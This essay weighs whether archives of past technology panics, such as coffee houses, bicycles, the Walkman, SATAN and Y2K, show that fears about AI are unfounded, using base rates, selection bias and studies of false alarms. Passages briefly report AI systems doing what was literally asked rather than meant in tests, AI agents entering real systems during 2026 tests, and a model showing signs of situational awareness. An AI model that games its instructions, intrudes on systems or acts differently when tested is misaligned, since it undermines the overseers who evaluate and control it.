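Alexander then remembered an argument from his own side. Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. Russell uses the story to warn people against being too sure that superhuman AI is impossible. Alexander had found it helpful when he first heard it, but he now saw that it had the same structure as the coffee thread, since Russell was using one person's mistake about atoms to suggest that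 other people may be wrong about AI.

### Three ways to read it

Alexander looked for a reading that would make sense of both stories. One possibility is that each is an existence proof, a single example showing that something can happen. The coffee story shows that a widespread fear can be mistaken, and the Rutherford story shows that an expert can be wrong to call something impossible. Such an example refutes anyone who claims to be absolutely certain, but few people do, and it gives someone who is merely confident little reason to change their mind. For example, a lottery ticket holder is right to expect to lose even though somebody wins nearly every week.

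Perhaps the story is meant to remind people of a rule they already believe. Someone who hears about coffee may think of the panics over marijuana and video games, and remember that people often worry about nothing. But Alexander could just as easily list dangers that people ignored for too long, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To justify favouring one set of examples over the other, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thought nobody had shown this and that it might be impossible. He admitted that insisting on such proof would eliminate more than 90 per cent of what people say to each other.

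The remaining possibility is that coffee is one modest piece of evidence among many. Alexander compared this to someone arguing that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. Good tanks don't decide a war, but enough facts of that kind could add up to a strong case. How much each fact counts depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose a hundred things matter in a war, and the speaker looks for one in which Russia is ahead. They will almost certainly find one even if Russia is losing, so a listener learns almost nothing from it. The listener would learn a little if the speaker had picked one of the hundred at random and found Russia ahead.

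The coffee thread resembles the deliberate search, and so does the archive, because Anslow looks for fears that now seem foolish. Alexander added that even a fair sample of old fears would be weak evidence, because there is so much more direct evidence about whether a particular thing is dangerous.

He ended by saying he still didn't know what people who make the argument are thinking. I think he gave up slightly too soon.

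Both stories are useful as answers to bad arguments, but neither helps to decide how dangerous AI is. The coffee story is a good reply to someone who says that so many people would not be frightened unless something were wrong, and the Rutherford story is a good reply to someone who argues that superhuman AI must be impossible because a famous scientist says so.

### The kings had a point

In a footnote, Alexander observed that the fear of coffee houses was reasonable. Rulers thought people would plot against them there, and people did. Meetings in coffee houses contributed to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 and to the French Revolution a century later.

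Charles II of England had tried to prevent this. In December 1675 he ordered the country's coffee houses to close, but he withdrew the order within days, after an outcry. Thirteen years later his brother, James II, lost the throne. Coffee houses were only one of many places where people talked politics, and James might have lost the throne without them, but Charles was right that people used them for political talk.

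Like Linton with the bicycle, he foresaw a real change that most people today welcome. McBride's announcement of the Anslow interview says that coffee "helped trigger the Enlightenment", so both sides of the AI debate seem to agree that coffee houses changed society a great deal. People who expect AI to change society as much can't take much comfort from the coffee example unless they are confident that they will like the result.

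### What defenders said

Several readers of Astral Codex Ten thought Alexander had missed the point. One suggested that people are relying on a rule he had not considered, that most threats "drummed up by people who stand to gain" from them don't come true. The reader's example was a Herman Melville story about a salesman who scares people about lightning to sell them lightning rods. The rule explains why people put coffee, overpopulation and AI on the same list although they have little else in common. It also fits the alcohol sellers who objected to coffee.

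The rule is sensible when a stranger is at the door selling lightning rods. It is less useful for AI, because people can gain from either message. Safety organisations raise money by warning about AI, and investors make money if people stop worrying. Hinton left his job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, which suggests he was not warning people for profit. A warning can also be true when the person giving it does profit, since lightning does sometimes burn down houses.

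Other readers took the coffee thread as a comment on prediction in general. One wrote that people are bad at it, and that when big things happen, usually nobody predicted them. The same reader then concluded that every new prediction of doom should make people feel safer. That is absurd, because a town doesn't become less likely to flood when more people forecast floods.

A better defence came from a discussion of complaints about young people. Teachers who say that pupils are getting worse often hear that Plato said the same. One reader explained that the quotation is useful because the ancient complaint sounds exactly like the modern one, so older people may always see the young that way, whatever the young are like. This is the argument from identical complaints again, and the reader's conclusion that "we need proper metrics" instead of impressions is sensible.

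Others pointed out that the popular version of the quotation is fake, and that Athens did decline in the century after Plato's youth. One quotation also cannot show that the complaint is constant. The archive's many examples are better evidence for that, at least over the past two centuries.

Readers also argued about the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail in 2000 because many stored years as two digits. One complained that people now remember it as a case of experts being humiliatingly wrong, although programmers had spent years fixing the problem. Another recalled that in late 1999 some people still insisted, wrongly, that the repairs could not possibly be good enough.

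A third reader had expected at least some serious damage because, by their estimate, about half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare. Very little happened even to those businesses. Someone suggested that they used standard software that its makers had already fixed, so the repairs protected people who had never heard of them. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion could confirm it. Anyone who wants to use the millennium bug as a warning or reassurance about AI would first have to find out how much of the danger the repairs removed.

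Alexander's opponents also have an answer to his list of ignored dangers. In *the technology bucket error*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that it is hard to say which technologies AI resembles, so people should compare it with all of them. On this view, more examples give a better estimate, and technology as a whole has done far more good than harm. Another participant replies that the answer depends on whether the comparison includes weapons, and on how bad the worst cases could be. More examples do help if they are of the right kind, but the safety records of a hundred kitchen appliances, which could help predict whether the next toaster will be safe, reveal very little about the safety of a new explosive.

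### Losing is not the same as being wrong

Much of this debate mixes up two predictions. One is that opposition to AI will fail, because people will get used to the technology and governments will not stop it. The other is that the fears behind the opposition are false. Ng expects the alarm to die down, and Grady and Castro expect the public to embrace AI. They may well be right about public opinion, since the archive has many examples of people accepting what they once feared.

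But people accepted cars, which kill more than a million people a year, and they accepted leaded petrol too. Opponents of a technology can lose because it is cheap or enjoyable, or because its makers have more money than its critics. Woodbridge's rule against headphones failed because the police never enforced it. Pedestrians wearing headphones still walked in front of trains.

Opponents of a technology can win even when their fears have little basis. New York once banned free legal advice on the radio, but the ban didn't prove that listeners had been in danger. Likewise, if governments restrict AI heavily in the next few years, that won't prove that AI was about to kill anyone.

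A government deciding whether to allow a dangerous experiment needs to know whether the opposition is right, and it can't learn that from how quickly people got used to the Walkman. Its position differs from that of a company deciding whether to build a data centre, which needs to know whether the opposition will win.

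## What a list of past false alarms can and cannot show

A government judging a new warning could learn from old ones if it knew how each turned out. This table applies the four questions to the best-known cases. Bicycles, the Walkman and Wiener each have two rows because each case involves predictions that turned out differently.

| Case | Prediction | Who made it, and how widely | What happened | Response |
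|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles and health | Chronic illness, infertility, "bicycle face" | A few doctors, against most of their colleagues | The illnesses did not come | Advice on posture and dress, which many women ignored |
| Bicycles and independence | Women would escape supervision | Clergymen and columnists, but also supporters | They did, and most people now approve | Ridicule and calls for chaperones |
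| Novels | *Werther* would cause suicides | Reviewers and officials in several countries | No proof of an epidemic; a few imitators are possible | Bans in some places |
| Calculators | Pupils would lose their arithmetic | Many teachers, a few of whom protested | Little loss overall, a small one at about age nine | Schools kept drill and some tests without calculators |
| Walkman and safety | Accidents and deafness | Local officials, newspapers, a hearing expert | Some deaths, and a real risk to hearing | Headphone laws in some towns and states |
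| Walkman and isolation | Withdrawn, lonely listeners | Psychologists and columnists | No sign of it in surveys of students up to 2009 | Very little |
| Wiener on jobs | Mass unemployment within 20 years | Wiener, with wide press coverage | It did not come | Unions did not adopt his plan |
| Wiener on literal machines | Machines would do what people asked, not what they meant | Wiener | It happens in tests, with little harm so far | Evaluators look for it |
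| SATAN | A wrecked internet | Security officials and consultants | It did not come | Fixes, which many sites never installed |
| Claude Mythos | Serious attacks by people without much skill | Its maker and others | Unresolved | Restricted access |
| Coffee houses | Plots against the crown | Rulers, including Charles II | People did plot there | A closure order that lasted days |

In most of these cases a respected person gave the warning and the new thing spread anyway, but the predictions varied in accuracy. Four failed or have little evidence behind them: illness among cyclists, loneliness among Walkman listeners, the unemployment Wiener predicted, and a wrecked internet. Another four came at least partly true, though most people are now glad about two of them, women's independence and political talk in coffee houses. The evidence on novels and calculators is mixed, and it is too early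 to judge the prediction about Mythos.

However, four failures in eleven is not a base rate. Nobody drew these cases at random, and merging the two rows on bicycles or adding one on elevators would change the fraction. Some results are also easier to interpret than others, because people ignored some of the warnings and acted on the rest.

### Picking the failures

An invented example illustrates selection on the outcome. Suppose newspapers raised 200 alarms about new technologies over a century, of which 140 were false and 60 were true. A curator who wants to amuse readers picks 100 of the false ones. A reader who treats the collection as representative will conclude that all the alarms were false, when only 70 per cent were and the other 60 alarms deserved attention.

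Every clipping in the curator's collection is genuine. Adding the other 40 false alarms wouldn't help, because the collection would still be 100 per cent false alarms. The reader would have seen the same 100 clippings if newspapers had raised 1,000 alarms and 900 of them had been true. Since the collection looks the same in both centuries, the reader can't use it to work out which one they live in. It does show that there have been at least 100 false alarms.

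Anslow is less strict than this imaginary curator, but nobody has counted the warnings he passed over.

People also quote selectively. Historical Blindness' *Raging Against the Machine*, an essay from a history podcast, re-examines the quotations that supposedly show great writers feared books. Martin Luther did call the multitude of books a great evil, but he was complaining about people who write out of vanity or for money, and elsewhere he called printing God's greatest gift. Edgar Allan Poe objected that so many books made it hard to find correct information. The essay also discusses a French crowd that destroyed an early telegraph because they suspected someone was using it to send secret messages to royalists in prison, not because they feared the machine.

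None of these people predicted a harm from technology that then failed to appear, so a curator who includes them overcounts false alarms.

### How much alarm counts as evidence

The archive does support one general claim, that people greet nearly every new technology with alarm. Some simple arithmetic shows what follows from this.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new technologies are seriously harmful, and that people raise alarms about 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 90 per cent of the rest. That makes 95 alarms about harmful technologies and 810 about the others, or 905 altogether. Someone who hears an alarm about one of these technologies and knows nothing else about it should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of serious harm from 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent (95 in 905).

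The likelihood ratio here is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. A ratio of 1 would mean that alarm was no evidence of harm, so alarm is nearly worthless as a warning. The absence of alarm would be more informative, since only 5 of the 95 technologies that frightened nobody (about 5 per cent) are harmful.

In this example nearly 90 per cent of alarms are false, enough to fill a very large archive. Because 90 per cent of the technologies are safe, a new one is about 90 per cent likely to be safe whether or not anyone has kept a record of false alarms. The record only shows that people should not raise their estimate of the danger much when they hear another alarm.

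If people discount the alarm, their estimate of the chance of harm returns to 10 per cent, not to zero. They then have to look at other evidence, such as what the technology does in tests. Suppose researchers find a particular dangerous fault in 60 per cent of harmful technologies and in 10 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 technologies, they would find it in 60 harmful ones and 90 harmless ones, so a technology with the fault would have a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. These figures are invented too, and the starting figure of 10 per cent depends entirely on the reference class. But unlike general alarm, a finding that is much more common in harmful technologies than in harmless ones can change the estimate a great deal.

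A person can dismiss most of the alarm and still worry about AI. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus says AI companies have more power than they deserve, and he blames people who say superhuman AI is close. But he thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even 10 or 20 years would not be much time to prepare.

### A hundred false alarms in a row

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating whether a run of results will continue. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives a chance of (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) that it will happen next time. The rule assumes that every possible rate was equally likely before the first trial, and the added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from ever reaching 0 or 1.

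If none of 100 alarms has been true, the chance that the next one is true comes out at 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent. That is the best result the strong form of the curated-history argument could produce.

The rule's estimate holds only if nobody selected the 100 cases by how they ended. The rule also gives 1 per cent for the imaginary curator's collection, although 30 per cent of the alarms in that century were true. For all 200 alarms, of which 60 were true, it gives an accurate estimate of 61 in 202, or about 30 per cent.

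The past cases must also be comparable with the new one and count as separate tests. Anslow's headlines about robots taking jobs span a century, but they describe a few waves of automation, often in the same country, and more headlines about the same waves would not add more tests. If there have been four such waves, none of which brought lasting mass unemployment, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 6 chance that the fifth will, or about 17 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

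Whether the small remaining risk is acceptable also depends on how bad the outcome would be. A parent can ignore a 1 per cent risk that a comic will spoil a child's taste in books, but no airline would fly a plane that had a 1 per cent chance of crashing.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Some researchers have checked other people's lists of false alarms. The lists come from a dispute over the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act against a suspected danger before anyone has proved it. Critics say the principle leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm.

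In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. A regulator must have acted on the suspected risk, for instance with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later research must also have given at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 to 95 per cent, that the activity didn't pose that risk. They relied on international expert panels where these existed, then on national bodies, and otherwise on journal articles.

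| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk raises another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only four of the 88 passed. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it wrongly expected a blight to destroy much of the harvest again, and in 1976 the government prepared for a swine flu epidemic that never came. From 1977 American law required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which had given rats bladder cancer. The mechanism apparently doesn't matter in humans, but no one could have known that at the time. American regulators were also slow to let food producers kill germs with radiation. Blight and influenza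 aren't technologies, so only saccharin and food irradiation are much like the entries in Anslow's archive.

The 2007 study's count doesn't support its broad conclusion that concern about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution. The researchers upheld four of the 88 complaints, but that isn't the share of alarms that are false, because the 88 exclude any case where a government regulated something harmless and nobody complained in print.

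Four works supplied most of the complaints, so the sample reflects what a few writers found annoying. One was *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), a group that campaigns against what it considers unfounded scares. It says that in some of its cases people had exaggerated "a very small risk". By that definition, a scare can be unfounded even when the risk is real. Hansen and Tickner asked whether the risk was real, so they were bound to reject some of ACSH's cases.

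Their definition leaves out some obvious false alarms. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies later found no link, but in the meantime vaccination rates in the United Kingdom had fallen. Because no government restricted the vaccine, the case isn't a regulatory false alarm, but it was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and a harmful one. Still, not all eleven unregulated cases were false alarms. One was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

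In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that the researchers had called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. If he is right, their method may explain why they found so few false alarms. Their list of real risks does contain some debatable entries, such as the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, which many food scientists consider safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

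Even so, the study is a good reason to check a list of foolish fears before trusting it. If Cox were right about half of the 28 real risks, 14 real dangers would still have been listed as false alarms. The 28 include asbestos in schools, lung cancer from second-hand smoke and the destruction of the ozone layer.

### Lists of true warnings, and a fairer one

Hansen and Tickner's chapter belongs to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which is mostly about warnings that people ignored for too long, such as those about lead in petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. The volume's editor chose its subjects with an editorial team and an advisory board. For an earlier volume of 14 case studies, published in 2001, the editors invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms but received no suitable examples.

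Someone who had read only these two volumes might think that nearly every warning is true. That would be the same mistake as judging all warnings by the clippings. An honest editor could fill a book with the 60 true alarms from the invented century of 200.

Each collection is useful for studying how people go wrong. The agency's case studies describe businesses that obstructed action and officials who preferred to leave things as they were, and Anslow's clippings show how editors write when something new annoys them. But combining the two collections doesn't produce a base rate, because no one knows how many cases either one leaves out.

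Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a fairer way to choose cases. As Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* explains, he took 31 health alarms from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had selected because they were publicly controversial. In many of them, Lawless couldn't have known who would turn out to be right. Mazur judged them with about 30 years of hindsight. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* names several of the alarms, including thalidomide, asbestos, oral contraceptives and the sweetener cyclamate.

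Mazur also looked for clues that a newspaper reader could have used at the time, and the best was the source of the warning. Warnings from scientists working in a conventional way at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. This is more useful than a single failure rate because someone who hears a new alarm can find out where it came from.

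Thirty-one cases is not many, and they all concern health. Even in hindsight, people disagree about whether some alarms were false. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur's book as a source for the claim that the alarm over mercury in fish was false, but they classify mercury in fish as a real risk.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for fears of technology in general. On a forum popular with people who worry about AI, one of them proposed spending up to $20,000 on a spreadsheet of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. It would record whether the people making the claims were also building the technology, and whether the claims could have withstood scrutiny at the time. The proposer hoped the spreadsheet would help answer sceptics of AI risk. Because that aim could bias the selection, it would be better for someone else to choose the cases. A researcher could collect every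 alarm about technology from newspapers published on randomly chosen dates, and look up the outcomes only after completing the list.

### "The doomers were right"

In an October 2025 blog post, algon33 argues that many of the old fears came true, including several standard examples of silly predictions. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people worse at reciting long poems from memory. People now sing together less and let children roam alone less than they used to. The author thinks most of these inventions were worth having anyway, but that people of earlier times might look at modern life and see much of the ruin they had predicted.

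The author admits that the old doomers got many details wrong. They tended to say that coffee houses would destroy society, when a more accurate prediction would have been that rebels would meet there. They also underestimated the benefits.

The post is a useful correction, but some of its evidence is thin. It says that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but gives no figures. The author also chose examples that fit, so the post has the opposite selection bias from the archive. Vague predictions, such as that television would change how people read, are also easy to get right.

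The post's better point is that almost any change people live through will eventually have defenders who have known nothing else, so a long list of accepted changes is less reassuring than it looks.

This applies to fears that AI will change work, education or friendship. A generation that grows up with AI companions may see nothing wrong with them, but that wouldn't prove today's critics were mistaken. It doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to get used to it.

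### Warnings that prevent the harm

Some warnings look foolish later because people acted on them. Nitrites, which producers add to bacon and ham, prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists began to worry that nitrites react with other substances in the body to form nitrosamines, which can cause cancer. ACSH lists the alarm that followed as one of the great unfounded scares.

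In 1978, however, the US Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and combine it with vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. According to Hansen and Tickner, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines within a year of a monitoring programme starting. The average amount of nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level. It is unclear how many cancers this prevented, and the number may be small. But because bacon has changed since 1975, people's experience of eating it today can't show whether the earlier worry was justified.

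The ozone layer is a better-known example. In 1974 chemists warned that gases from refrigerators and spray cans could destroy it. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is slowly recovering. A book published in 1994 still presented the danger as exaggerated, which is why the ozone warning is among the 88 cases.

Warnings that succeed can later look like false alarms. Suppose that in the invented century people acted on 30 of the 60 true alarms and prevented the harm. A later reader who looks only at outcomes will see 170 alarms after which nothing bad happened, and put the false-alarm rate at 85 per cent instead of 70. If people had prevented the harm in all 60 cases, every alarm in the archive would look false.

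But anybody whose prediction fails can say that the warning worked, so they need evidence that it did. One test is to look at places where nobody acted on the warning. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus that resembled the influenza of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate all 200 million Americans. Only 40 million received the vaccine, but the virus didn't reappear among the other 160 million or anywhere else in the world that winter, so the vaccine can't explain why there was no epidemic.

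Acting on this false alarm did harm. By mid-December the authorities had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people. One scientific adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the signs of an epidemic were clearer, but others feared that distributing it would then take too long.

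Hansen and Tickner don't think Ford's decision was clearly wrong, given what people knew and how many might have died. A false alarm can be reasonable, just as it can be reasonable to buy fire insurance for a house that never burns down. Few people who laugh at an old clipping ask whether the writer had good reasons at the time.

### What the record says about jobs

The curated-history argument works better against some fears about AI than others. Its strength also depends on whether someone uses it only to ask for better evidence (the weak form) or to conclude that the fear is unfounded (the strong form).

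History is most helpful on jobs, because economic historians have studied whole periods instead of collecting amusing cases. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) traces worry about machines from the Industrial Revolution to the Great Depression and gives three reasons why predictions of widespread unemployment were mostly wrong. Early machines could do only a limited number of things. They also created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Finally, inventors developed new products that gave rise to whole industries, which economists of the time largely failed to foresee.

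Some later forecasts did no better. In 1995 Jeremy Rifkin quoted with approval a union leader who expected that by 2025 as little as 2 per cent of the world's labour force could produce everything people wanted.

Yet some workers in the Industrial Revolution suffered badly. Factories wiped out the handloom weavers' trade within a generation after 1815, and the incomes of most people who worked at home or as independent artisans fell while factory wages rose. One estimate puts the rise in British wages between the 1780s and the mid-1850s at less than 30 per cent. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the gains in productivity, so any long-run improvement may well have come too late for someone weaving in 1815.

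Mokyr and colleagues doubt that AI will cause permanent mass unemployment. In a summary for the LSE, they add that governments can now do much more to help people who lose their jobs. But they find it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different, since future machines may be able to reason, see, hear and make quick decisions. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a response to their article, stresses that machines used to replace human backs and hands but are now replacing brains.

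The weak form of the argument works well here. Anyone who predicts that AI will soon leave most people without work should explain why people won't find new kinds of jobs, as earlier generations did. The strong form leaves out the weavers, whose fears were correct. It also assumes, as Andreessen did, that people will always be worth hiring, and only evidence about AI can show whether that is true.

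### Learning and cyberattacks

People can check fears about learning by testing pupils, so they hardly need history to judge them. The weak form is right that a teacher's feeling that chatbots are ruining her class deserves some caution, since earlier teachers felt much the same about calculators. But the Turkish trial found a learning loss among pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot. One such trial is better evidence about chatbots than any number of clippings about the slide rule, and it contradicts the strong form.

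The archive offers one close comparison for cyberattacks, SATAN. It isn't a perfect match for Mythos, and even if it were, one false alarm would be very little evidence. Laplace's rule would still give a 1 in 3 chance that the next such alarm is true.

AI agents entered or tried to enter real systems during tests in 2026, so warnings that they might do so were not false alarms. Warnings of a major disaster are still unresolved. The weak form of the argument is useful against exaggeration, like the language some experts used about SATAN, but accepting the strong form would mean ignoring incidents that have already happened.

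### Extinction

A list of past false alarms is least helpful for judging warnings of human extinction. Anyone who reads an old warning that humanity would die out lives in a world where it hasn't, so the list would look the same whether humanity had been safe all along or had been lucky several times. Philosophers disagree about how strong survival is as evidence, but it can't count in the same way as the absence of the illnesses people predicted for cyclists, because doctors would have noticed those illnesses if they had occurred.

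There are also few comparable cases. One that sceptics could use more often is the "grey goo" fear, popular in the early 2000s, that tiny self-copying machines would get out of control and consume everything around them. One group expected such technology within about ten years and wanted a single international body to control its development. Some people who took the idea seriously now warn about AI.

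Engineers have made little progress towards such machines, which turned out to be extremely difficult to build. The people who expected them soon were wrong, so their dates for AI deserve some suspicion too. But as with Wiener, a wrong date is little evidence of what the machines would do if they existed. AI companies, by contrast, already have systems that work and improve every year, though this doesn't show that the systems will ever be able to kill everyone.

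Another difference is that some of the people warning about AI are also building it. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, writes that he and his colleagues at Anthropic were "a little frightened" by where the technology was heading. He also points out that the company's Sonnet 4.5 model showed many more signs than before of being aware of its situation. Clark is an insider, but he also has a product to sell, and Mazur's finding about scientists at orthodox institutions doesn't clearly apply to him. His claim about the model is better evidence than his account of his fear, because outside researchers can test the model themselves.

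The weak form is therefore still somewhat persuasive. Widespread dread is poor evidence that AI will kill everyone, and forecasters with a bad record should not expect people to trust their dates. The strong form would need a long, unselected list of comparable dangers that never materialized, and nobody has one. Even with 100 such cases, Laplace's rule would give about a 1 per cent chance that the next warning of extinction was true.
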